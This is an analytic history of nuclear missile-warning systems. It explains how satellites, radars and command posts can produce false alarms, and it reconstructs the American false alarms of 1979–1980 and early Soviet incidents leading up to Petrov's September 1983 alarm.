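# Telling malfunction, spoofing and genuine attack apart in nuclear warning data

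## What does a missile-warning system measure, and how can it be wrong?

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers, communication lines and command posts that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for incoming ballistic missiles. The first American missile-warning radars date to 1961 and the first infrared warning satellites to the 1970s, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. The Soviet Union built a comparable system, and Russia runs its successor. The people on watch have very little time, because an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact and a submarine-launched missile can take much less.

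Missile-warning systems produce false alarms, which are warnings of attack when no attack is under way. The cause may be a malfunction, meaning an unintended failure of hardware, software or procedure, or it may be sunlight on a cloud. In principle it may also be spoofing, which means deliberately making a sensor, data link or display report something false. Spoofing could also hide a real attack. Officers on watch have minutes to decide whether an attack is under way. Cause attribution, the work of establishing what produced the warning, usually comes afterwards and can take days or longer. Identifying who was behind a deception would be a further step. Cause attribution uses some of the same evidence as the officers' decision, so the two are easy to confuse, but an officer can decide whether an attack is under way without knowing what caused the warning.

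Two official documents describe much of the American warning chain. Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote the first, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, for the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms that June. The second is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear deterrence, issued in September 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026) quotes the instruction at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, but cautions that a later instruction may have superseded it and that newer equipment may have replaced some of what it describes.

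### From a rocket plume to an event report

An infrared satellite measures the brightness of many small patches of the earth in narrow infrared bands. Software and people later judge whether a bright patch is a missile.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the older American warning satellites, those of the Defense Support Program (DSP), detected missiles. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the last two had been retired by October 2026. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) has replaced them, but the older design makes it easy to see where errors get in. A DSP satellite sat in geostationary orbit and spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of roughly 6,000 infrared-sensitive pixels across the whole visible face of the earth. Each pixel recorded the light from a square about a kilometre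 across. The designers chose wavelengths (2.7 and 4.3 micrometres) that water vapour or carbon dioxide absorbs, so that most of the sunlight reflected from low cloud would be absorbed as it crossed the lower atmosphere twice. A filter on board then subtracted whatever in the picture varied slowly and compared the rest with a preset threshold. The satellite sent every signal above the threshold to the ground, whether real or false. Comparing each scan with those ten seconds earlier and later removed most of the false signals, because a missile will usually have moved into another square in that time, while a glint off a cloud usually won't have.

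Each of these steps has a drawback. The air that absorbs reflected sunlight also hides the missile for about the first minute of flight, until it has climbed to 10 or 15 kilometres. Lowering the threshold lets in more glints, but raising it risks missing a launch, and Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". Because of the filter, only about half a per cent of the collected data reached the ground, whereas Soviet engineers apparently sent down nearly all of theirs and so built up a detailed record of the natural background. American engineers would have had much less to go on if they later wanted to know what an odd signal had looked like before filtering.

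Sunlight still gets through sometimes. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), Forden described two ways this can happen. A thunderhead can rise above most of the water vapour that would have absorbed its reflection, or the sun, a low cloud and the satellite can nearly line up, so that the cloud reflects light more like a mirror than a white wall. Forden's worst case is a storm front crossing the edge of the visible earth at a slant, with one thunderhead after another catching the light. That would look like movement, which the ten-second comparison treats as the sign of a missile. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a rare alignment of this kind, with sunlight reflecting off high cloud, caused the Soviet alarm of September 1983. Faster scanning helps because a natural event then has to match more points on a trajectory, but Forden put more trust in a second satellite looking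 from another direction, because the cloud would not reflect the sunlight towards it.

The satellites' signals go to a ground station, chiefly the one at Buckley in Colorado, where computers and operators turn them into event reports. Hayes quotes Strategic Command's division of the warning task into three roles:

- Detection is picking out an event, such as a launch, from background noise (aurora, solar glare and interference are the instruction's examples) and from the known satellites.
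- Discrimination is working out, from features such as location and heading, whether that event threatens American interests.
- Notification is passing the result to the command centres, by computer or by voice.

Strategic Command treats performance in each role and the rate of anomalous reports as a trade-off that its staff can adjust, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

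The three roles also fail differently. When detection goes wrong, the system reports a missile that doesn't exist. When discrimination goes wrong, it treats a harmless missile, or something very like one, as a threat. Notification can go wrong with no event at all, as in June 1980, when a failed chip wrote missile counts into outgoing messages. Strategic Command also lists operator errors. An operator may release reports of one real missile twice under two track numbers, put the missile in the wrong category, or fail to release the report. Event data also travel over both a fast path and a slower one built to survive attack, so a processor at the receiving end has to delete the second copy. If it didn't, one launch could presumably look like two.

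How many anomalous reports are tolerable depends on what people will do with them. Strategic warning goes to the president and other national leaders and can influence decisions about using nuclear weapons, so Strategic Command requires it to be "unambiguous, timely, accurate, and continuous". Theatre warning tells forces in one region that a shorter-range missile may be about to land on them. Theatre commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which means they want the fastest possible report and accept more false reports in return. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a theatre report. In a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one, which removes a guard against accidental release when it would do the most harm.

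Regional and strategic warning draw on the same satellites and ground station, and Hayes worries that a regional error could pass quickly into the strategic system, though he gives no case of that happening. His stronger objection is to Strategic Command's repeated demand for unambiguous information. He thinks basing procedures and decisions on such a notion is "often misleading if not delusional". The document that makes this demand also admits that anomalous reports occur, and the two can be reconciled only by supposing that comparing sources resolves the ambiguity somewhere between the sensor and the president.

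### A second kind of physics

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes, so it registers a solid object and its path whether or not an engine is burning. Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two types of sensor relying on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, confirm an attack. Hart and Goldwater called it a long-standing and critical feature of the American design in 1980. The reasoning is that whatever fools one sensor will seldom fool the other. Sunlight on a cloud top can fool an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In October 1979, an American radar reported a launch after detecting a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, which had no launch plume for a satellite to find.

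Radar takes time to confirm a satellite warning, however. According to Hart and Goldwater, satellites detect both land- and submarine-launched missiles shortly after launch. Coastal radars pick up the submarine-launched missiles within minutes, northern radars pick up the ICBMs several minutes after that, and one more radar detects the ICBMs near the end of their flight. Satellites therefore provide the only evidence during the first part of an ICBM's flight. Waiting for confirmation is most dangerous with the missiles that have the shortest flight times, because those missiles could destroy much of the warning network itself.

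Coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command rated its infrared or radar coverage of a threat area green, the best grade, once it reached 75 per cent. The instruction uses the term "stereo coverage" for two infrared satellites watching the same plume. This locates the plume more accurately and protects against glare, but it is not dual phenomenology, because both sensors are of the same kind.

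It is also unclear how strictly the United States applies the rule. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that it triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat. That is hard to reconcile with the practice of 1980, when satellite data alone could start the first formal conference and one radar's mistake about a rocket body had recently led to the second. The rule may have been introduced later, or it may govern a more formal declaration than a call between duty officers. Other countries may handle it differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensor types, together with optimism about using artificial intelligence to identify false alarms, could undermine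 dual phenomenology there. The worry makes sense if fusion means that officers see one merged result and can no longer check each sensor type separately.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket that resembled an American Trident submarine missile. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues reconstructed why it looked like a Trident. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon, then coasted up into view behind the rest of the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The nosecone also came off at a height and speed similar to a Trident's. The rocket was flying away from Russia, which should have been reassuring, but its course crossed the path ICBMs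 would take from the main American Minuteman fields to Moscow. A high-altitude nuclear burst there could have blinded the radars ahead of a larger attack.

As far as outsiders know, the radars accurately tracked a real object, and the error was in identifying it. Russia's satellites could see the American ICBM fields, and Forden and colleagues think the absence of launches there persuaded Russian leaders that no coordinated attack had begun. But those satellites could not watch the oceans from which Tridents would be launched, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Much of this is inference from physics and satellite orbits, since no government has released the official details.

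### Four command posts and three conferences

Dual phenomenology protects against sensor errors but not against errors that enter later, where data from both sensor types pass through the same computers and communication lines.

In 1980 American missile-warning data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars fed all four directly. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed the results to the other three. An officer at the Strategic Air Command could therefore see two separately computed displays for submarine-launched missiles, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. NORAD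 also sent filler messages continuously so that the other posts could tell its lines were open. The filler had the format of a real attack message, with zeros for the missile counts.

Command posts that receive the same warning data can still assess an attack differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that all four posts have the same data available when the system works properly. A few years later, *Attack Warning* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that NORAD's computer system and the one at the other three posts did not process or display warning data identically. Two posts could therefore reach different assessments of the same nuclear attack, with "some momentary confusion" about its size. This can happen without any malfunction, because two sets of programs that each work as designed can produce different results from the same input.

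The auditors said a discrepancy could occur but gave the details only in a classified version, so its size is unknown. The Pentagon then planned to give all four posts a standard system by about 1990, so the finding is no guide to present equipment. It does matter for interpreting older incidents. In June 1980, officers correctly judged that the data were bad, partly because the command posts' displays disagreed. If working displays can also disagree, this is weaker evidence of bad data than it seems.

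When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the four posts began a formal conference. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who joined | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | To evaluate the sensor data, until NORAD's commander judged that a threat to North America was present or absent |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To determine the nature of the threat and direct first steps to help forces survive |
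| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To respond if the threat persisted |

Display conferences were routine, and thousands were held in 1979 and the first half of 1980. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. At the level between these two, a false alarm begins to have physical effects, because protective steps can include sending aircraft into the air, which an adversary may be able to see. Some steps came even earlier. Until the summer of 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. The conference names may have changed since then, as the 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

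### Five explanations for one display

A missile warning on an officer's screen could have any of five causes, which enter the warning chain at different points.

| Explanation | Where it enters | What the officer may find |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Ahead of the sensors | Infrared detections, then radar tracks in a plausible order, unless the attack has already damaged the sensors |
| Real but harmless event | Ahead of the sensors; the mistake comes in detection or discrimination | Genuine data from at least one working sensor |
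| Malfunction | Any link, from the sensor to the display | Almost anything, including missile counts with no sensor data behind them |
| Misplaced test or exercise data | Processing computers, links or displays | A coherent attack on the screen while the live sensors stay quiet |
| Deception | A sensor, a data link or a display | Any of the above, or a clear screen during an attack |

Test data on a live display are, strictly speaking, a malfunction of procedure, but they have their own row because they look so different from the output of a broken part. A failing chip produces nonsense, whereas people design an exercise to resemble an attack, which is why the simulated raid that reached NORAD's computers in November 1979 was so convincing. The difference between an exercise report and a real one can be slight. In the voice procedure that Hayes quotes, a theatre launch report has the same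 wording in both cases, except that the operator starts a drill by saying "exercise, exercise, exercise".

Of the five rows, deception has the least public evidence. Cortino and Murphy list "AI-enabled deception" with cyber attacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion among the threats that American nuclear command systems must withstand, but they describe no instance of anyone spoofing a warning system. An officer should still consider deception when data fit one of the other four rows, because a competent deceiver would try to produce such data.

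More than one explanation in the table can be true at once, so finding a row that fits does not rule out the others. A real launch can take place during an exercise. The first warheads of an attack can cause malfunctions by destroying radars and cutting lines, which leaves data missing or garbled. An adversary could add false reports to a real raid. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem after the June 1980 alarms, when officers recognised within minutes that the data were wrong but then had some confusion while they looked for the source. The senators asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after the stray data, and whether any checklist could cover every such combination. They did not answer either question. Finding a faulty component explains the numbers it produced, but the officer still has to go back to the sensors to check whether missiles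 are also in the air.

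## How did American operators recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

American command posts often received ambiguous data. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences that officers had called because a detection might threaten North America. That is about two a week, on top of 3,703 routine ones. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device might send false information two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

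Officers moved up to a threat assessment conference only four times in those eighteen months: in October and November 1979, in March 1980 and on 3 June 1980. The fault behind the 3 June alarm also produced false warnings on 28 May and 6 June, but neither led to such a conference. Much of the detail comes from Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The Pentagon's command centre connected Odom to these conferences by telephone, and he usually wrote Brzezinski a note soon afterwards.

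One of Odom's earlier notes shows that an officer may need to know little about a fault to discount the warning it causes. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978, which ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at PARCS, the radar that detects ICBMs near the end of their flight. A real attack should have set off the satellites and the northern radars well before PARCS had anything to track, so Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD was still gathering the details of the error when he wrote.

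### A single radar track, 3 October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre put Odom into another threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars, at Mt. Hebo in Oregon, had reported with "high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's operations officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH conference, a more urgent call that would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

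A second radar relies on the same physics as the first, so the lack of a detection there was not dual phenomenology, but it was a reason to doubt a report from one site. Waiting for the impact is a much more drastic check, because it gives a definite answer only after all the warning time has run out.

Odom found the call "chilling". He heard NORAD repeating that it had high confidence in the system and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that remained. Confidence in the system seems to have meant that the equipment was working, but working equipment can still raise a false alarm. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. NORAD's officers said separately whether they judged North America to be under attack.

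The cause of the October alarm is less certain than the official list suggests. Hart and Goldwater blamed a falling rocket body. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look "less probable", and that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. There was no sign of a malfunction either, and he thought the cause might stay unknown indefinitely. The senators, writing a year later, may have had better information or may have repeated the most plausible guess. The duty officers had rejected the warning without knowing what had caused it.

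### A simulated raid on live displays, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The missiles were part of a simulated attack that had somehow passed from a test of NORAD's computers to the live warning displays.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the data had the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. PBS reports that the attack appeared at the same time on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon centre and the alternate centre in Maryland, so an officer who telephoned another post to compare screens would have heard that they matched.

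In a memorandum to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the indications as false. Within a minute, however, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning contradicted sensor data they received directly rather than through NORAD's computers. NORAD's own staff began to notice the contradiction at about the same time. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way.

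The sensors are the only clue Brown described, but he mentioned other anomalies, so there may have been more. The lack of launch reports from the sensors was persuasive only because officers could see that the sensors were working. On a display of missile counts, a satellite whose link had failed would look much the same as a working one that had detected no launches.

The Pentagon centre had meanwhile convened a threat assessment conference. By Brown's account, it judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two figures may cover different intervals.

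Accounts also differ over what the forces did. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, with neither the president nor the defense secretary aboard. According to PBS, the launch centres for Minuteman missiles also received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bomber and missile forces went on "full alert", but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown is probably right about formal alert levels because, although he wanted to reassure the president, he was writing within two weeks of the event about orders that the White House could check. Missile crews could have received a warning without any change in their alert level.

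Test data reached the live system twice more in March 1980, but nobody mistook it for an attack. On 5 March, the computer of a new West Coast radar, not yet in service, treated one simulated target as real. The next day, during a test of the satellite link, a wrongly set switch in Australia sent test data out as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the second error caused no alarm because all the users had had 72 hours' notice, a general was supervising, warning lights showed that a test was in progress, and the command posts were already talking on an open line. Officers therefore already knew that simulated missile data was being sent, whereas in November 1979 they had had to work out from the sensors that the raid was false.

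### Real missiles on an unusual track, 15 March 1980

The alarm of 15 March involved real missiles, which Soviet forces launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Early in a flight, the warning computers can project only a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

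The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. At 9:32 NORAD and the Pentagon centre convened a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes later the conference ended, because the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Officers could not dismiss this alarm by checking for silent sensors, because the sensors were correctly reporting a launch. Launches from this site were not unusual, which gave officers some reason for calm but did not rule out an unusual target. The rest of the flight settled the question. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

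The sources differ on the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater give four, while Odom, writing the next day, mentions two tracks and the impact of "both missiles". The conference may have dealt with only two of the four, though neither Hart and Goldwater nor Odom says so.

The General Accounting Office (GAO) later confused this incident with the one in October. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) correctly lists the Mt. Hebo radar under 3 October and the Kuril launches under 15 March, but on the next page it attributes the March alarm to Mt. Hebo. This is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts the report's own list, and the Kurils lie thousands of kilometres from a radar that monitored the waters off Oregon.

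### Spurious 2s, 28 May to 6 June 1980

The last group of alarms came from the failed chip that put 2s in place of zeros in NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD's own warning display received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. Brown described the sequence of events to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

For six seconds on 28 May, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by the northern radars. The alternate centre in Maryland briefly showed a different number. The alarm ended before anyone could act on it, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

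The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted more than half an hour. The timings below come from Brown, and some details come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Time from first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Nothing at the other posts | Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
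| Under 2 minutes | | The Strategic Air Command sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 missiles, attributed to the northern radars | |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon centre: 200 missiles | The senior duty officer there convened a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | 220 ICBMs, all marked as having already landed | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference and asked for NORAD's assessment. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. NORAD reported that there was no attack |
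| 32 minutes | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 minutes | | The Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

Between the first two waves of false data, the Strategic Air Command's display cleared, and its crews received orders to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. By then the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June.

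The bomber crews' orders are poor evidence of what the officers believed. Brown told Carter that the Strategic Air Command took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A week later, Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that the United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in earlier decades, but now kept them on the ground. There they could survive an attack only if crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely it might look in retrospect.

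Operators recognised the alarm as false without finding the fault. Some days later, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that nobody knew what had triggered the displays.

After the false alarm of 3 June, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The other command posts were still connected, so they received the false data as a warning. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and its crews started their engines again. Two minutes after the first false display, the posts were in a missile display conference, and NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the numbers. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded that this time the alert did not escalate to a threat assessment conference and the president's aircraft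 did not move. The Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

Brown's memorandum describes the 6 June false alarm only as a recurrence that a newly installed software check had failed to catch. Hart and Goldwater's report adds that NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the error. In a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) confirms that NORAD had restored the earlier configuration.

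### Three reasons to disbelieve the displays

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the 3 June data were wrong. They had relied on three observations:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers from NORAD did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

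The table shows an illogical pattern. The count rose from two missiles to 200, the screen cleared, and then 2,020 missiles of another type appeared. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly finished a half-hour flight, although it had been empty a few minutes before.

Of these three observations, only the absence of sensor detections bears directly on whether an attack is under way. Erratic counts and mismatched screens are good evidence that something has gone wrong between NORAD's computers and the other posts. In November 1979 operators had to rely almost entirely on the absence of detections, because the simulated raid unfolded as a real one might and the main command posts displayed the same thing.

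Some officers also had less access to the sensors than others, because the northern radars reported only to NORAD. An officer at the Strategic Air Command who saw 2,020 missiles attributed to those radars could look for satellite detections on the same display board, but had to ask NORAD about the radars. Asking NORAD worked well in June 1980, because the fault lay downstream of its displays, but in November 1979 the false data were on NORAD's displays too.

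Hart and Goldwater left open whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, and the June 1980 alarms show that this was a realistic concern. The command posts needed 32 minutes to close the 3 June incident, about as long as an ICBM takes to arrive. A genuine warning during that time would have reached people who had just decided that their displays were faulty. NORAD quickly and correctly judged the 6 June alarm false, probably in part because it had seen the same erroneous data three days earlier. If missiles had been in flight that afternoon, the same experience might have slowed everyone's response. Brown assured Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

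### How the conference launched an aircraft

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts were already convinced the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference on 3 June. The duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference was also a signal for other commands to protect their forces, and Pacific Command began preparing its airborne command post for take-off as a normal part of the procedure. NORAD's commander then confirmed there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway.

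Brown gave Carter much the same explanation, that Pacific Command launched the aircraft because the conference had been convened. According to the White House fact sheet of 5 June, the command was responding to the false indications themselves. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) states that the reasons "remain mysterious" and that the aircraft stayed up for several hours. The senators' version seems the most likely, since they had interviewed the people involved and it agrees with Brown's. If it is right, staff in the Pacific responded correctly to the level of the conference, which the duty officer had raised for a different reason, and nobody there misjudged the warning data.

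### Who woke Brzezinski, and when?

Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told the best-known story from these months in a memoir, as he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report the launch of some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was getting its aircraft off the ground. Odom rang back to say that the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches.

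The National Security Archive's 2012 account places Odom's reported call to Brzezinski on 9 November 1979, whereas Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation, that someone had loaded exercise tapes into the computer, matches the November alarm, but most of the other details fit June better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., the count climbed in jumps, and spurious 2s could produce 2,200, though not 250. Odom was certainly listening that night, because the National Security Archive's 2020 collection quotes his remark on the June conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". That does not prove that he rang Brzezinski, and neither of Brown's memoranda to Carter mentions such a call. June is the better guess, and Brzezinski or Gates may have added the tapes from the more famous November incident when retelling the story.

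### Did the human safeguards work?

Officials concluded after every incident that machines had erred and people had caught the error. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the total system had worked properly "in a real sense", and denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. At the State Department, Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, compared the computer to a burglar alarm that had no direct part in any decision to retaliate. Brown proposed telling journalists that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. The GAO was less comfortable, and wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

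The record partly supports the officials, since officers rejected each warning within minutes and nobody launched a bomber or a missile. But half a dozen successes in peacetime cannot support a claim about all false alarms, and Brown was less sure in private. Six days before he proposed that line for the press, he told Carter that the hardware and software failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

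Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, has criticised this optimism. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, he thinks the same false data could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers might have been quicker to launch bombers. The Archive's documents and the senators' figures allow a rough check of the first possibility. If the 147 potentially threatening detections fell at random over eighteen months, the chance of one occurring within any given half-hour was about one in 180. That is small for a single incident, but the cumulative chance grows over decades of false alarms. Such a coincidence would have deprived the officers of their best evidence, which was that the sensors had detected nothing. They could still have compared the few real tracks with the hundreds displayed, but that mismatch is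 harder to judge in two minutes.

Sagan also complains that officials blamed a 46-cent chip or the wrong tape when the fault lay in how they had designed and run the system. There is good evidence for this. NORAD had recognised the risk of testing on its live computers before November 1979 and had asked for a separate machine, but the request failed for lack of funds. In its fact sheet of 5 June 1980, the White House said that all testing was moving to a separate computer. The next day NORAD looked for its fault on equipment that still fed the other command posts, and bomber crews started their engines. Sagan treats these events as "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems will keep producing. His argument that defence officials were reluctant to learn from them seems a little harsh, since NORAD did not send up fighters in June as it had in November, and after 3 June the command posts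 kept a permanent voice line open, which probably helped to shorten the next incident.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, worried more about how warnings would be used. In the late 1970s, American planners added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still in progress. Blair argued that this weakened an older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that a Soviet nuclear attack was under way or had already happened. He also reported that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alerts.

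Odom had made a similar objection from inside the White House in the autumn of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, he opposed the new option because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack. After the June alarms, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, since the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command could not be left to investigate themselves. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond later rather than "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

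Bartholomew's comparison with a burglar alarm is fair if the president can wait to see whether an attack has happened. Under a plan to launch before the first warheads land, the president would have to act on the alarm. In November 1979, officers took nearly six minutes to reject a false raid, even though every sensor was working and no crisis made a raid seem likely.

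## How did Soviet operators judge their alarms, up to September 1983?

American officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mainly because their sensors were working and had not detected any missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty on 26 September 1983, could not dismiss his false alarm that way, because it came from a satellite that had apparently registered real light from the direction of the American missile fields.

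There is much less public evidence on Soviet alarms than on American ones. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russia's nuclear forces for decades, describes documentary evidence as "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become public. That is hard to check, because an alarm that one command post quietly dismissed might not appear in any memoir.

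### Training data in the Far East

Soviet radar sites and satellite centres reported to the command post of the early-warning army. Warnings then went to the Air Defense Forces and on to the General Staff, the top military command. Some alarms apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before any officer had assessed them.

On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. As a demonstration, the unit's commander switched the combat computer to training mode without warning his superiors. The exercise simulated Chinese missiles heading for the Soviet Union, and the site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

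Podvig does not explain how the army's officers recognised the mistake. They probably could not have checked the report against satellites, because the few Soviet warning satellites then in orbit were experimental, and even their operational successors could detect launches only from the American ICBM fields. The officers may have telephoned the site. The commander's silence had created most of the danger. By contrast, the American test data sent out as real in March 1980 alarmed nobody, because every user knew about the test.

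A similar error followed in March 1979, when staff were using the trajectory of an American missile to calibrate the system and the system processed it as real. Podvig takes both cases from one Russian history published in 2003 and adds only that neither triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

An incident from the mid-1970s suggests how readily Soviet officers disbelieved their equipment. A technical malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, but all the others decided the order was a mistake and ignored it. They were right, but officers with the same habit might also have ignored a genuine order.

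### A satellite system in its first year

The Soviet Union formally accepted its warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), for service in December 1982, nine months before Petrov's alarm. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers stopped fitting them in 1983. Two satellites failed in July and August 1983.

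Seven early-warning satellites were working on the night of the alarm. Forden and colleagues give nine, the number in the full design, which the system did not reach until 1987.

Each Oko satellite followed a long, narrow orbit, and for about six hours a day it could see the American missile fields at the edge of the globe. American satellites looked down on the whole face of the earth instead. From Oko's angle, a missile that had climbed a few miles would show up against black space. According to PBS, the designers also expected this slanting view to reduce false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite. With seven satellites in orbit, more than one could usually see the fields, so sunlight was less likely to affect every satellite in view at once. It isn't clear whether a second satellite had a view on the night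 of the September 1983 alarm.

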